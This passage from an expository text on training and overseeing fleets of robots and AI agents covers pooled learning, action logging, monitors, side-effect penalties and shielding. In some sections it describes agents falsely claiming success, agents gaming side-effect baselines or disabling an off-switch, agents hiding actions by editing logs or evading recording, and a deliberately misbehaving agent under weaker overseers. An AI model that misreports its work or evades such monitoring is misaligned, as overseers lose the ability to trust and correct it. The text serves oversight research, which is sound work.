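### Ninety-six robots training one policy

Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua University, the robot maker AgiBot and the computing company Infinigence AI ran the largest such experiment covered here. In October 2026 they reported training shared policies on fleets of up to 96 two-armed AgiBot robots. The five tasks were arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a phone charger and putting the phone away, screwing together a stool, and packing a phone and its accessories into a box.

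For each task, the researchers first trained π₀, an existing model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, on human demonstrations. Then people watched robots carry out the task and took over when something went wrong, and the model learned from these corrections. The main experiment started with the resulting policy. From then on, operators only labelled each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the table.

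The central service could imitate the successes, but it also had to determine which parts of them were worth practising. Its method, called FERT, uses the failures to decide:

1. Successful attempts go into a shared store. When an attempt fails, the service takes up to three seconds of the recording, ending a third of a second before the attempt stopped.
2. It searches every stored success for the passage that looks most similar, comparing both the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. It keeps the ten best matches and adds a second of recording on either side.
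3. Each one-second stretch of successful movement has a priority. The service multiplies the old priorities by 0.88 and increases those of stretches that overlap the matches.
4. Training draws stretches in proportion to their priority and makes the policy more likely to repeat those movements. The updated policy then goes back to the robots.

For example, when a robot failed to get the second flower into the vase, the search found cases where other robots had succeeded. The policy then trained more often on that step, but it never imitated the failed movements.

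To test each policy, Yu and colleagues ran 120 trials, 60 on each of two robots that had contributed no training data. These are the success rates for the largest fleet on each task, alongside those of six people operating the robots by remote control:

| Task | Robots | Starting policy | After fleet training | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arranging | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
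| T-shirt folding | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Phone charging | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Stool assembly | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Phone packaging | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |
| Mean | | 81.0% | 97.3% | 80.7% |

The gain on flower arranging is one extra success in 120 trials, but the gains on phone charging and phone packaging are far too large to be luck. They also carried over to two robots that had not taken part in training, although both were the same model as the rest of the fleet.

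Small fleets did much worse. With eight robots, training lowered the success rate from 81.7% to 75.0% on stool assembly and from 79.2% to 70.8% on phone packaging. Every task ended below its starting point at the smallest fleet size tried, though on flower arranging and T-shirt folding the drop was only two or three trials. Yu and colleagues suggest that small fleets may not have collected enough varied successes to match the failures they encountered. The starting policies had learned from several robots, so under the simple model, further training on only a few could also have pulled them towards the quirks of those machines.

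The robots differed even though they were all the same model. During the 96-robot run, some succeeded in most of their attempts while others failed in most. Training on human corrections from a single robot cut success on stool assembly from 63.3% to 1.7% when the researchers tested the policy on the two other robots.

Training on human corrections also stopped improving as fleets grew, as these results for phone packaging show:

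| Robots in training | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human corrections | 32.5% | 65.0% | 67.5% | not tried | not tried | not tried |
| Fleet's own successes | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

On phone charging, training on corrections reached 59.2% with four robots and stayed there with eight. On stool assembly, it fell from 80.0% with eight robots to 63.3% with sixteen. One possible reason is that people could not watch and correct so many robots at once. These results are not directly comparable with those from training on the fleet's own successes, which started from a policy that had already learned from corrections, while training on corrections started from demonstrations alone.

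The comparisons with other methods have a similar weakness. FERT's mean of 97.3% beat the 85.8% of RECAP, which also learns from fleet data and human corrections, but some of that lead may come from having more data. RECAP had about 1,400 recorded attempts at phone packaging to learn from, while the 96-robot run produced 9,834.

Pooling successes alone was not enough. In a test with 16 robots on phone packaging, Yu and colleagues turned off the search for matching passages, so that training drew on all stored successes equally. Success fell to 64.2% from 86.7%, below the starting policy's 79.2%. Leaving out the extra second on either side of each match reduced success to 57.5%. Sending updated policies to the robots every 100 training steps instead of every 500 gave 75.0%. An operator who pools experience without tuning these details could easily end up with a worse policy than before.

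### What the robot fleet cost

Each robot collected data for the same amount of time regardless of fleet size, so 96 robots gathered roughly 24 times as much experience as four. The study therefore shows that a larger fleet with more total experience trains a better policy in the same number of hours, but not that pooling reduces the total robot time needed to reach a given level of performance. Sixteen robots working six times as long might have done as well as 96, but nobody tested that.

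The 96-robot run took a little under seven hours, not counting lunch, and used about 660 robot-hours, which would take a single robot working eight hours a day more than 80 days. The computing power needed grew with the fleet, because the system used one training process for every four robots. The cloud cluster had 48 data-centre graphics processors. Each attempt at phone packaging produced about 1.6 gigabytes of data, for a total of roughly 15 terabytes over the run.

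Faults wasted surprisingly little robot time. The researchers recorded 30 incidents on 22 robots, including lost network connections, computers that ran out of memory and failed sensors. Some incidents hit several robots at once, so the researchers counted 19 separate events, one every 22 minutes. These took up only 8.3 robot-hours, or 1.3% of the total, because the system restarted only the affected robot's software and let the other robots continue. The restart also discarded any movement the centre had calculated for the robot before the fault. Otherwise the robot could have carried out a movement meant for an earlier scene, and the system would have trained on the mismatch without raising an error.

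Yu and colleagues used the recorded timings to estimate how other designs would have performed. Restarting the whole fleet for five minutes after every fault would have kept 86% of the attempts. Making every update wait until each robot had finished an attempt would have kept only 33%, mostly because resets and attempts varied in length. For a fleet of 1,024 robots, their model predicts that five-minute restarts of the whole system would leave only 29% of the time for collecting data, compared with near 99% if only the affected robots restarted. These predictions assume that faults stay as frequent per robot and mostly independent, and they leave out failures of the cloud service.

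Faults caused little of the robots' idle time. Outside the lunch break, an average of only 65 of the 96 robots were carrying out a task. The rest were mostly waiting for people to reset the table or for other pauses to end. FERT removed the need for people to demonstrate or correct movements during this stage, but people still had to label and reset thousands of attempts. In a fleet like this one, faster resets could save far more robot time than eliminating every fault.

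### Sharing lessons as text

Language-model agents can pool experience without changing any weights. One agent writes down what it has learned, and others read it before they act. The lesson is available immediately, but each agent that uses it needs extra computation to read it.

In DeLM, coding agents share a task list and a record of findings. Two DeLM agents finished the ten command-line tasks faster than a lone agent, both with Claude Opus 5.5 and with GPT-6 Astra. The pair cost less than the lone agent with Claude Opus 5.5 ($17.91 per task against $20.31) but more with GPT-6 Astra ($13.65 against $9.01).

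Mao and colleagues also found a benefit with a smaller model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, DeLM with Gemini 3 Flash solved 66.1%, about 11 percentage points more than the best alternative, and ran about twice as fast as Claude Code. In a separate test, agents had two hours to rebuild a program from scratch. DeLM's versions passed up to 19.9 percentage points more of the hidden tests than Claude Code's, and DeLM matched Claude Code's final result in half the time. These agents shared lessons only within a single job, so the results provide little evidence of whether a lesson from one customer's job would save work on another's.

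In *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026), agents set up 200 software applications, from medical imaging tools to business systems, as practice environments for other agents. Each agent could draw on a shared memory of strategies from previous set-ups, which was meant to make later ones faster. Another agent periodically condensed this memory.

Aggarwal and colleagues also used pooled experience for ordinary training. They trained a small, two-billion-weight model on a stronger model's successful trajectories across many applications. The small model did better as the number of applications in the training set grew, and it outperformed models twice its size. Its training also carried over to applications outside the training set. These results support training on varied experience, as long as the model's input identifies the application it is working in.

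Which way of sharing a lesson takes less compute depends partly on how often agents need it. If every agent in the hypothetical fleet read a 200-word lesson before each action, the fleet would process 40 million words a day. The service could cut that to 400,000 by retrieving the lesson only for the 1 action in 100 where it is relevant. Training the lesson into the shared policy takes more compute at first, but agents do not have to read it again.

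A false lesson is easier to remove from a shared text memory than from trained weights. An operator who finds one in the text can delete it at once, while removing it from the weights may take another training run. This matters because a shared memory can spread a false claim to the whole fleet, whether it began as a mistake or an attacker planted it. Aggarwal and colleagues found that agents often claimed to have finished setting up software that was still on the wrong screen or contained made-up data, so they had a separate agent check the screenshots and logs.

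## Recording what agents do and recognising harmful behaviour

A monitor can check screenshots and logs only if the fleet kept them. Pooled training can work with only observations, actions and rewards, but monitoring also requires records of what the agent's instructions were, whether it had permission to act and what other agents were doing at the time.

### What a usable record holds

This is how a record might look for the deletion that the gate refused on agent 802's server:

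| Field | Example | What goes undetected without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Agent 802 | One agent making the same mistake again and again |
| Policy version | Version 31 | A fault that arrived with an update |
| Instruction | Keep the disk below 80% full | An action that is harmless in itself but outside the task |
| Observation | Disk 96% full, folder unopened for a year | Whether the agent had bad information or misjudged good information |
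| Proposed action | Delete the folder | Attempts that a gate refused, which leave no trace on the disk |
| Permission used | Maintenance account | Access that the agent should not have had |
| Result | Refused, folder still there | Actions that seemed to succeed but did something else |
| Links to other agents | None | A mistake that began with another agent |

Ordinary software logs mainly show whether each operation succeeded, but an agent can do harm even when every operation succeeds. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that schedules medical appointments. A patient asks it to find a new slot but to keep the old appointment until it has confirmed the new one. The agent cancels the old appointment first, then finds no other slot. The booking system reports no errors, so the mistake is visible only to someone who has both the instruction and the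 order of the actions. In another example, an agent follows all the usual steps to reimburse a sightseeing tour as a conference activity, and only the text of the receipt shows the mistake.

Links are useful when a mistake starts with one agent and shows up in another. In a refund service that Wang and colleagues describe, one agent checks the refund policy and passes its finding to a second agent, which requests the payment. The first agent uses the wrong name for a field, so the payment system rejects the second agent's request. An operator who saw only the error message would start by repairing the second agent instead of the first.

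The identity field is only useful if each agent has its own identity. If all 1,000 agents log in to a database through one shared account, the database's log shows all their actions under one user. The result should come from the environment instead of the agent, since Aggarwal and colleagues found that agents often wrongly claim success. Wang and colleagues also recommend saving the agent's memory and the state of its environment at each step, so that an operator can later reconstruct what information the agent had.

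### How much to keep, and for how long

Recording everything agents do can be expensive. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and credit histories. They argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be impractical, and that the bank should log less detail and monitor its riskiest agents most closely. They point to network security, where operators often record only one data packet in 1,000.

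That kind of sampling works because an attack on a network usually involves many packets, but a harmful deletion may produce only one record. If the invented fleet kept 1 record in 1,000 at random, it would store 200 a day and catch a harmful action about once every 50 days. Patterns across agents would be even harder to detect, because the chance of keeping both records of a suspicious pair is one in a million.

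A better compromise is to keep a short record of every action and the full content only for risky ones. At one kilobyte each, short records for the whole fleet would take up 73 gigabytes a year. Adding a one-megabyte screenshot to each would bring that to about 73 terabytes. The operator should still keep the full content of a small random sample of actions classed as low-risk, to check whether they are.

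Operators have to keep records of what agents do for at least as long as it takes for harm to be noticed. If agent 802 had deleted the folder of tax records in January, the customer might not have noticed until the spring. An operator that discarded its records after 30 days could not then find out which agent deleted the folder, or whether other customers had lost folders the same way.

Long retention makes privacy harder to protect. Srikumar and Nguyen want the record format to specify what to log, who may read it and how long to keep it. Replacing names and account numbers with codes before the records are stored also helps. Each account must always get the same code, or the monitor can't detect that 100 agents are paying the same account. The code should also depend on a secret key, because otherwise a thief could run every possible account number through the coding function and look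 for matches. Codes don't help when the monitor needs the content itself, such as when it has to read emails to find leaked passwords.

An agent that can edit its own log can hide what it did, for example after an attacker has taken it over. The gate or the target system should therefore write the record, in a store that the agent cannot change. The store can also chain its records together using a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input does. The fingerprint of record *n* is

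*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ),

where *r*ₙ is the record and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the fingerprint before it. If somebody alters record 500, every fingerprint from there onwards stops matching. An intruder who controls the store could recompute the whole chain, so the operator should copy the latest fingerprint somewhere else, perhaps every hour. This does nothing about an action that nobody recorded in the first place. To find those, the operator can compare the store with the target system's own logs. If a database shows 501 deletions and the store has 500, one agent has found a way around the recording.

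### Five kinds of monitor

Monitors differ in what they take in, what they produce and how they go wrong. These are the main kinds, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Monitor | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Fields of a record, or a count | Allow or flag | Misses whatever its author did not foresee |
| Statistical baseline | Recent counts, rates and timings | Distance from normal | Flags unusual but harmless work, misses harm that looks routine |
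| Trained classifier | Text or features of an action | Score from 0 to 1 | Unreliable on cases unlike its training examples |
| Language-model judge | Instruction, trajectory and a description of harm | Verdict with reasons | Accepts a plausible but false explanation |
| Effect predictor | Current state and proposed action | Predicted state afterwards | Misses effects that its model leaves out |

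*Fixed rules* can catch some subtle faults. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system whose agents write and run data-processing code. Its monitor compares row counts, missing values and spending with set thresholds, without calling a language model, and returns one of five verdicts, such as "continue", "pause" or "abort". This can catch a filter that drops 95% of a table's rows without causing an error. But the same rule could flag a filter that correctly keeps only the 5% of customers who live in Wales. A rule about the order of cancelling and confirming could also have prevented the mistake with the medical appointment, if somebody had thought to write it.

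A *statistical baseline* replaces the hand-written threshold with a comparison to past behaviour. If an agent deletes *x* folders today, against an average of μ with standard deviation *s*, its score is

*z* = (*x* − μ)/*s*.

For an agent that deletes an average of four folders a day, with a standard deviation of two, a day with 14 deletions scores 5, which is very unusual. Deleting the tax records would not have stood out if it had been one of the day's usual four deletions.

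*ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) combines 20 signals, including response times, retries and the consistency of outputs, into one score from 0 to 100, then forecasts the score eight hours ahead. In a 15-day trial on six agent profiles, the best forecasting method was off by only 1.2 points on average. It predicted the direction of change correctly 76.8% of the time, but the score fell in 76.8% of cases, so predicting a fall every time would have done just as well. The trial included only two episodes of deterioration, and the score measures reliability, not harm, so the trial is weak evidence that such a score would give useful warning of harmful actions.

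A *trained classifier* needs examples of harm, but the worst kinds may not have happened yet. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) addressed this at Anthropic by writing plain-language rules for what a chatbot may and may not produce. A language model then generated examples of both, which the researchers translated and paraphrased for variety. When the rules change, an operator can generate new examples and retrain the classifier. The classifier also needs the examples of permitted content, so that it doesn't flag everything on a sensitive subject.

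A monitor that watches an agent work also has to judge unfinished trajectories, but its training labels usually apply to finished ones. Suppose two conversations have the same harmless opening and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 50%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) give most of the training weight to the passages that the classifier scores as most likely to be harmful, so the opening can keep a low score. They also average scores over 16 *tokens* (words or parts of words) during training, so that a single odd word does not count as harm.

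A *language-model judge* can look for mistakes by comparing a trajectory with its instruction, even if nobody has written a rule or collected examples for that kind of mistake. Wang and colleagues tested this on 32 simulated tasks, such as processing orders and managing configurations, with three runs of each. They planted a fault in 72 of the 96 runs, for example by making the agent select the wrong order. The monitor used the same language model as the agent. It flagged all 72 faulty runs and none of the 24 clean ones.

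That is a perfect score, but 24 clean runs are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 12%, 24 runs would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. If the invented fleet's 200,000 daily actions made up 20,000 runs, a 12% rate would mean about 2,400 false alarms a day. Real faults may also be harder to spot than planted ones, especially if the agent and the judge run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

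The test gives better evidence about timing. When repairs began only after a run had finished, 99% of runs ended with the correct result, but half of all runs had included an unsafe operation. Detecting faults during the run raised the share of runs without an unsafe operation from 50% to 87.5%. In the other 12.5%, the agent did something irreversible before the monitor checked again.

An *effect predictor* is meant to avoid this by working out what an action would do before the agent takes it. This is sometimes easy, as when a database counts the rows that a deletion would remove without removing any. In other cases the operator needs a simulator or a trained model of the environment, and the prediction is only as accurate as the simulator or model. A simulation of agent 802's server that left out backups would predict the same outcome for every deletion. The monitor also needs a way to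 judge how bad the predicted outcome is.

### Measuring side effects

An operator can't list every kind of damage in advance, so researchers have looked for general measures of how much an action disrupts the agent's surroundings. These measures compare the state after the action with a *baseline*, typically the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how much harder an action makes it to get to other states. *Relative reachability* is

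*d* = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*c*; *s*), 0),

where the sum covers every state *s* in the set *S*, *c* is the state after the action and *b* is the baseline. In a predictable environment, *R*(*x*; *y*) is γ^*N*, where *N* is the number of steps from *x* to *y* by the quickest route and γ is a number such as 0.9. If there is no route, *R* is 0. States that become easier to reach don't count, because the formula replaces negative differences with 0.

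For example, suppose the folder of tax records can be on the main disk, in cheaper storage or gone. Moving it, deleting it and restoring it from a backup each take one step, and γ is 0.9. The table gives the reachability of each state after four possible actions:

| Action | Main disk | Cheaper storage | Gone | Penalty *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Move to cheaper storage | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
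| Delete, with a backup | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Delete, without a backup | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |

The two deletions get very different penalties although the agent does the same thing in both. If restoring the backup took ten steps instead of one, the penalty for that deletion would rise from 0.06 to 0.41, so the measure also penalises damage that takes a lot of work to undo.

*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looks at goals instead of states. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, and the penalty is the total change in how well the agent could achieve them:

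penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

Here *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect for goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent's new reward is its task reward minus λ × penalty/scale. The scale is the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose agent 802's auxiliary goals are filing a tax return and storing a large video. If it does nothing, it could score 1 on the tax return but only 0.2 on the video, because the disk is nearly full. If it deletes the folder, it could score 0 on the tax return and 1 on the video, for a penalty of 1.8. If it moves the folder, it could score 0.9 on the tax return, because fetching the records takes a little longer, and 1 on the video, for a penalty of 0.9. The scale is 1.2. If freeing up the disk earns a task reward of 1 and λ is 1, deleting the folder is worth −0.5,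 moving it 0.25 and doing nothing 0, so the agent moves the folder.

Most of the penalty for moving the folder comes from the space it frees, and freeing space is the purpose of the task. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because an agent could otherwise gain abilities without penalty by avoiding shutdown. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people care about. In tests in small grid worlds, agents with randomly generated auxiliary goals avoided most of the side effects, and in one case five such goals were enough.

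The choice of baseline can introduce new problems. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. When they compared each state with the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. In another test, the agent got a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. When they compared each state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems.

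That baseline can miss delayed effects. If agent 802 scheduled a deletion for midnight, the disk would look the same immediately afterwards. Turner and colleagues' basic method failed a similar test, in which an agent could disable its off-switch one step before a shutdown. If the monitor has a good enough model, it can instead simulate events for some time after each choice. Krakovna and colleagues note that doing nothing can also be a poor standard. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car will crash, so spilling coffee in the car would carry no penalty when compared with that baseline.

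The exact version of relative reachability has to compare every pair of states, which is impractical outside small grid worlds. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by replacing the *Q* values with scores from a group of overseers. An overseer can be a small language model or a simple rule. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for the proposed action and for a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing. After each action the system adjusts its caution:

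λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

The loss ℓₜ is between 0 and 1 and measures how bad the outcome was, α is the target for the average loss, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The system becomes more cautious after harm and slightly less cautious after harmless actions. If enough caution always leads to a safe action, the average loss cannot exceed α in the long run. In tests on programming tasks, weaker overseers kept harm close to the target rate when supervising a stronger agent that the researchers had set up to misbehave.

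But a target rate allows some harm. Setting α at 1 in 10,000 would still permit 20 harmful actions a day in the hypothetical fleet. The formula also depends on harm being detected, so a loss that nobody notices makes the system less cautious when it should become more cautious.

### Harm that appears only across the fleet

Checking each action separately can fail when several agents act at once. Suppose a customer has two copies of a folder, and two agents each propose to delete a different copy. Each deletion gets a penalty of about 0.06, because the other copy would remain as a backup. If both go ahead, the customer loses the folder, and the penalty should have been about 0.63.

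Requests to a shared server can add up in the same way. If each agent may send ten requests a minute to any server, and all 1,000 choose the same one, that server receives 10,000 a minute. If it can handle only 3,000, it fails, although every agent has stayed within its limit. Cutting the limit to three requests a minute would protect the server, but it would also slow down the agents when they aren't all using the same one. A central monitor can instead count the requests each server receives and raise an alarm only when the total gets too high.

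The same method works for other fields in the record. The monitor groups recent actions by target, permission or source of the instruction, then looks for unusually large groups. It does not have to compare every pair of agents, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of records. Some of these groups will be innocent. For example, a theft in which hundreds of agents pay the same account looks much like hundreds of agents paying the same tax authority at the end of a quarter.

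Grouping alarms by policy version can reveal a bad update even if the monitor is too inaccurate to judge single actions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents get a new version and together take 20,000 actions a day. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate raises about 200 false alarms a day on them, give or take 14. If the update increases harmful actions from two a day to 50 and the monitor detects 90% of them, alarms rise by about 43 a day, three times the normal variation. The operator can then withdraw the update before the other 900 agents get it, without knowing which alarms were real. This is less reliable if false alarms come in clusters, as they may when the agents share a policy.

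### Why most alarms are false

A monitor that looks for rare events raises mostly false alarms unless its false alarm rate is extremely low. In the invented fleet above, a monitor with a 90% detection rate flags 18 of the 20 harmful actions a day. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it also flags about 2,000 of the 199,980 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 112 is real.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is

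*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *q* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely help, because there would still be 100 false alarms for every real one. To make half of the alarms real at a 90% detection rate, the operator would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.009%, or one harmless action in 11,000.

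The operator can also apply the monitor where harm is more common, such as to folder deletions. If one deletion in 100 is harmful, the original monitor finds nine of the ten harmful deletions in every 1,000 and raises about ten false alarms, so almost half of its alarms are real.

Another way is to send the alarms through a second, more careful check. If it keeps 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 16 real and 100 false alarms remain each day, so about one in seven is real. This greatly reduces the number a person might have to review. But the second check also discards some real alarms, so the monitoring misses about four harmful actions a day instead of two.

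These figures hold only if the 5% applies to actions the first monitor has already misjudged, which are harder to judge than ordinary ones. If the two monitors are similar models reading the same record, the second might repeat half of the first's false alarms, leaving 1,000 a day.

### Two-stage checking at Anthropic

A second stage also saves computing, because the monitor that needs more computing power runs only on what the lighter one flags. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on this for classifiers that stop its chatbots from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

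The first version ran one classifier on every user message and another on every model answer. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues report that this increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also report that the share of requests refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, equivalent to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, but that this rise was not statistically significant.

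Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the question, because an answer can seem harmless on its own. This used 50% more compute than the old system. They then added a smaller classifier in front, which passed about 10% of the traffic to the larger one, and compute use fell by a factor of 5.4. Updating the larger classifier would by itself have cut compute use to a third, so the two-stage design accounts for only part of the reduction.

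In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*. While a language model writes, it calculates internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by fixed weights and adds them up to get a score. The model has already calculated the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with eight billion for a small separate classifier. In tests that Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science Blog, linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

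Cunningham and colleagues ran this version in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of requests to the second stage, which combined the probe's score with that of a larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all requests. At those rates, the invented fleet would have 11,000 second checks and 100 flagged actions a day. The flag rate doesn't show how many of the flagged requests were harmful, and a system for judging conversations about weapons may not do as well when an agent deletes folders.

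The reported costs are consistent, but they are percentages of different things. Cunningham and colleagues put the cost of the final system at 3.5% of the cost of the old classifiers. If the old classifiers added 23.7% to the model's cost, the new ones add about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure of roughly 1%, but for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, and the percentage would be higher for a model that costs less to run. Anthropic also claims that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The fall is only about a third when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%.

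Using less compute does not seem to have made the system easier to get around. People paid to break it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, a lower rate than for the older designs. One reason may be that the probe and the larger classifier make different mistakes. Their scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, and combining them worked better than combining the two classifiers, which took more compute. An operator choosing a second check could look for one that makes different mistakes from the first.

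Many operators could not copy the probe, because it needs access to the model's activations, which companies that rent out models usually don't provide. They could still use a small classifier as the first stage. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, that design used 27.8% as much compute as the old system. If the old system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, this design would add about 7%.

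## Stopping or correcting an action before it takes effect

When a monitor flags an action, the gate can do more than let it through or refuse it. Agent 802's gate refused to delete the tax records. It could also have moved the folder to cheaper storage itself, waited for a person's decision, or carried out the deletion on a copy of the disk to see what would be lost. These are the main responses:

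| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The action is harmless or easy to reverse | Depends on the monitor being right |
| Refuse and give a reason | The agent can plan another route | The agent may get stuck, or try the same thing another way |
| Substitute a safe action | Something has to happen at every moment, as in a moving car | Somebody has to identify a safe action in advance |
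| Hold for a person | The action is rare, costly and can wait | People are slow |
| Run it in a reversible copy | The effects are hard to predict but stay on systems the operator controls | Can't take back anything that leaves the copy |
| Undo it afterwards | Reversal is cheap and complete | Others may act on the result first |
| Pause the fleet | Many agents have the same fault | Stops harmless work too |

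Undoing an action protects less than trying it first in a reversible copy. If an agent publishes a wrong price and the operator corrects it ten minutes later, customers may already have placed orders. If the agent publishes the price in a copy, customers don't see it until a check has approved it.

Pausing the whole fleet is expensive relative to the harm it prevents, unless the fault is widespread. Like failing closed, it holds up many harmless actions for each harmful one. Suppose each held action costs $1. At the invented fleet's usual rate of about 1 harmful action in 10,000, a pause is justified only if each harmful action would cost at least $10,000 or so. If a flawed update raises the rate to 1 in 100, the threshold falls to $100. The operator can often pause less than the whole fleet, such as only the agents with the new policy version, or only those agents' deletions.

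### How a shield works

A gate that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones can find the safe ones with a shield, which uses a written rule and a model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields for a single agent that learns by trial and error. Without a shield, such an agent may have to do harm to learn that an action is harmful.

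Engineers build a shield in four steps:

1. They write the rule in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The symbol □ means "always" and ¬ means "not", so □¬collision means that a collision never happens. Software translates the rule into a *finite automaton*, a simple machine that reads events one at a time and enters an error state if they break the rule.
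2. They describe the environment as a second automaton. This model can be coarse, because it only has to cover what matters for the rule. To prevent collisions it needs the agents' positions and moves, but not where the rewards are.
3. They combine the two automata into a *safety game* between the environment and the shield. In each turn the environment makes a move, the shield answers with an action, and the game goes to a new state. The environment wins if the game ever reaches an error state.
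4. A program calculates the *winning region*, the set of states from which the shield can avoid an error forever.

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a safe state in the same way, as one where some strategy keeps the run safe whatever the environment does. This is stricter than requiring that the rule be obeyed now. A car that is 5 metres from a wall and travelling at 15 metres a second has not crashed, but it is already outside the winning region, because with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 14 metres to stop.

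The program finds the region by elimination. It starts with *W*₀, all the states that obey the rule, and repeatedly calculates

*W*ₖ₊₁ = {*g* in *W*ₖ : for every environment move *l* there is an action *a* with δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) in *W*ₖ},

where δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) is the state that follows *g*. The first pass removes states in which the environment can force an error on the next turn. The second removes states in which it can force one within two turns, and so on until a pass removes nothing.

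All this work happens in advance. While the agent runs, the shield only has to look up whether the proposed action leads to a state in the region. Alshiekh and colleagues describe placing the shield either before the agent, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it replaces the chosen action only if that action is unsafe.

Newer tools reduce the work of writing the model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates a model of a simulated grid world with a single function call, then computes the shield once before training. One of its worlds has a slippery floor next to lava, so an agent may slip whatever it does. The tool therefore calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever touching the lava, and the user chooses a threshold for the shield. The tool builds its model from the simulation, so anyone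 shielding a real warehouse still has to check that the simulation matches the warehouse.

### One shield for two agents

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to several agents. A central shield checks the *joint action*, which is all the actions the agents propose at the same moment. It checks them together because whether one agent's move causes a collision depends on what the other agents do.

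Their example has two agents in a row of six cells, with blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4. Each can move left, move right or stay. The table shows the cells where blue and orange would end up:

| | Orange moves left | Orange stays | Orange moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue moves left | 2 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 2 and 5 |
| Blue stays | 3 and 3 (collision) | 3 and 4 | 3 and 5 |
| Blue moves right | 4 and 3 (collision on the way) | 4 and 4 (collision) | 4 and 5 |

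The model records only the distance *d*, which is blue's cell number minus orange's, here −1. With ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and", and blue's action first in each pair, the rule is

□¬((*d* = 0) ∨ (*d* = −1 ∧ ((stay, left) ∨ (right, left) ∨ (right, stay))) ∨ (*d* = 1 ∧ ((stay, right) ∨ (left, right) ∨ (left, stay)))).

The rule does not cover agents that are two cells apart, although they collide if both move into the cell between them. Solving the game shows that this joint action leads to *d* = 0, so the rule doesn't need a separate case for it.

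Suppose the blue agent's policy selects staying and the orange agent's policy selects moving left. The joint action (stay, left) leads to a collision, so the shield replaces it with (stay, stay). Under the principle of *minimal interference*, the shield changes a joint action only if it is unsafe, and then changes as few agents' actions as possible. Here it changes only the orange agent's action and gives that agent a penalty of −1 as a training signal.

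However, (stay, right) and (left, left) are also safe, and each changes only one agent's action. Minimal interference therefore does not determine which agent gives way. An operator whose agents work for different customers would need another rule to decide this, or the shield might delay the same customer every time.

### What happened in the experiments

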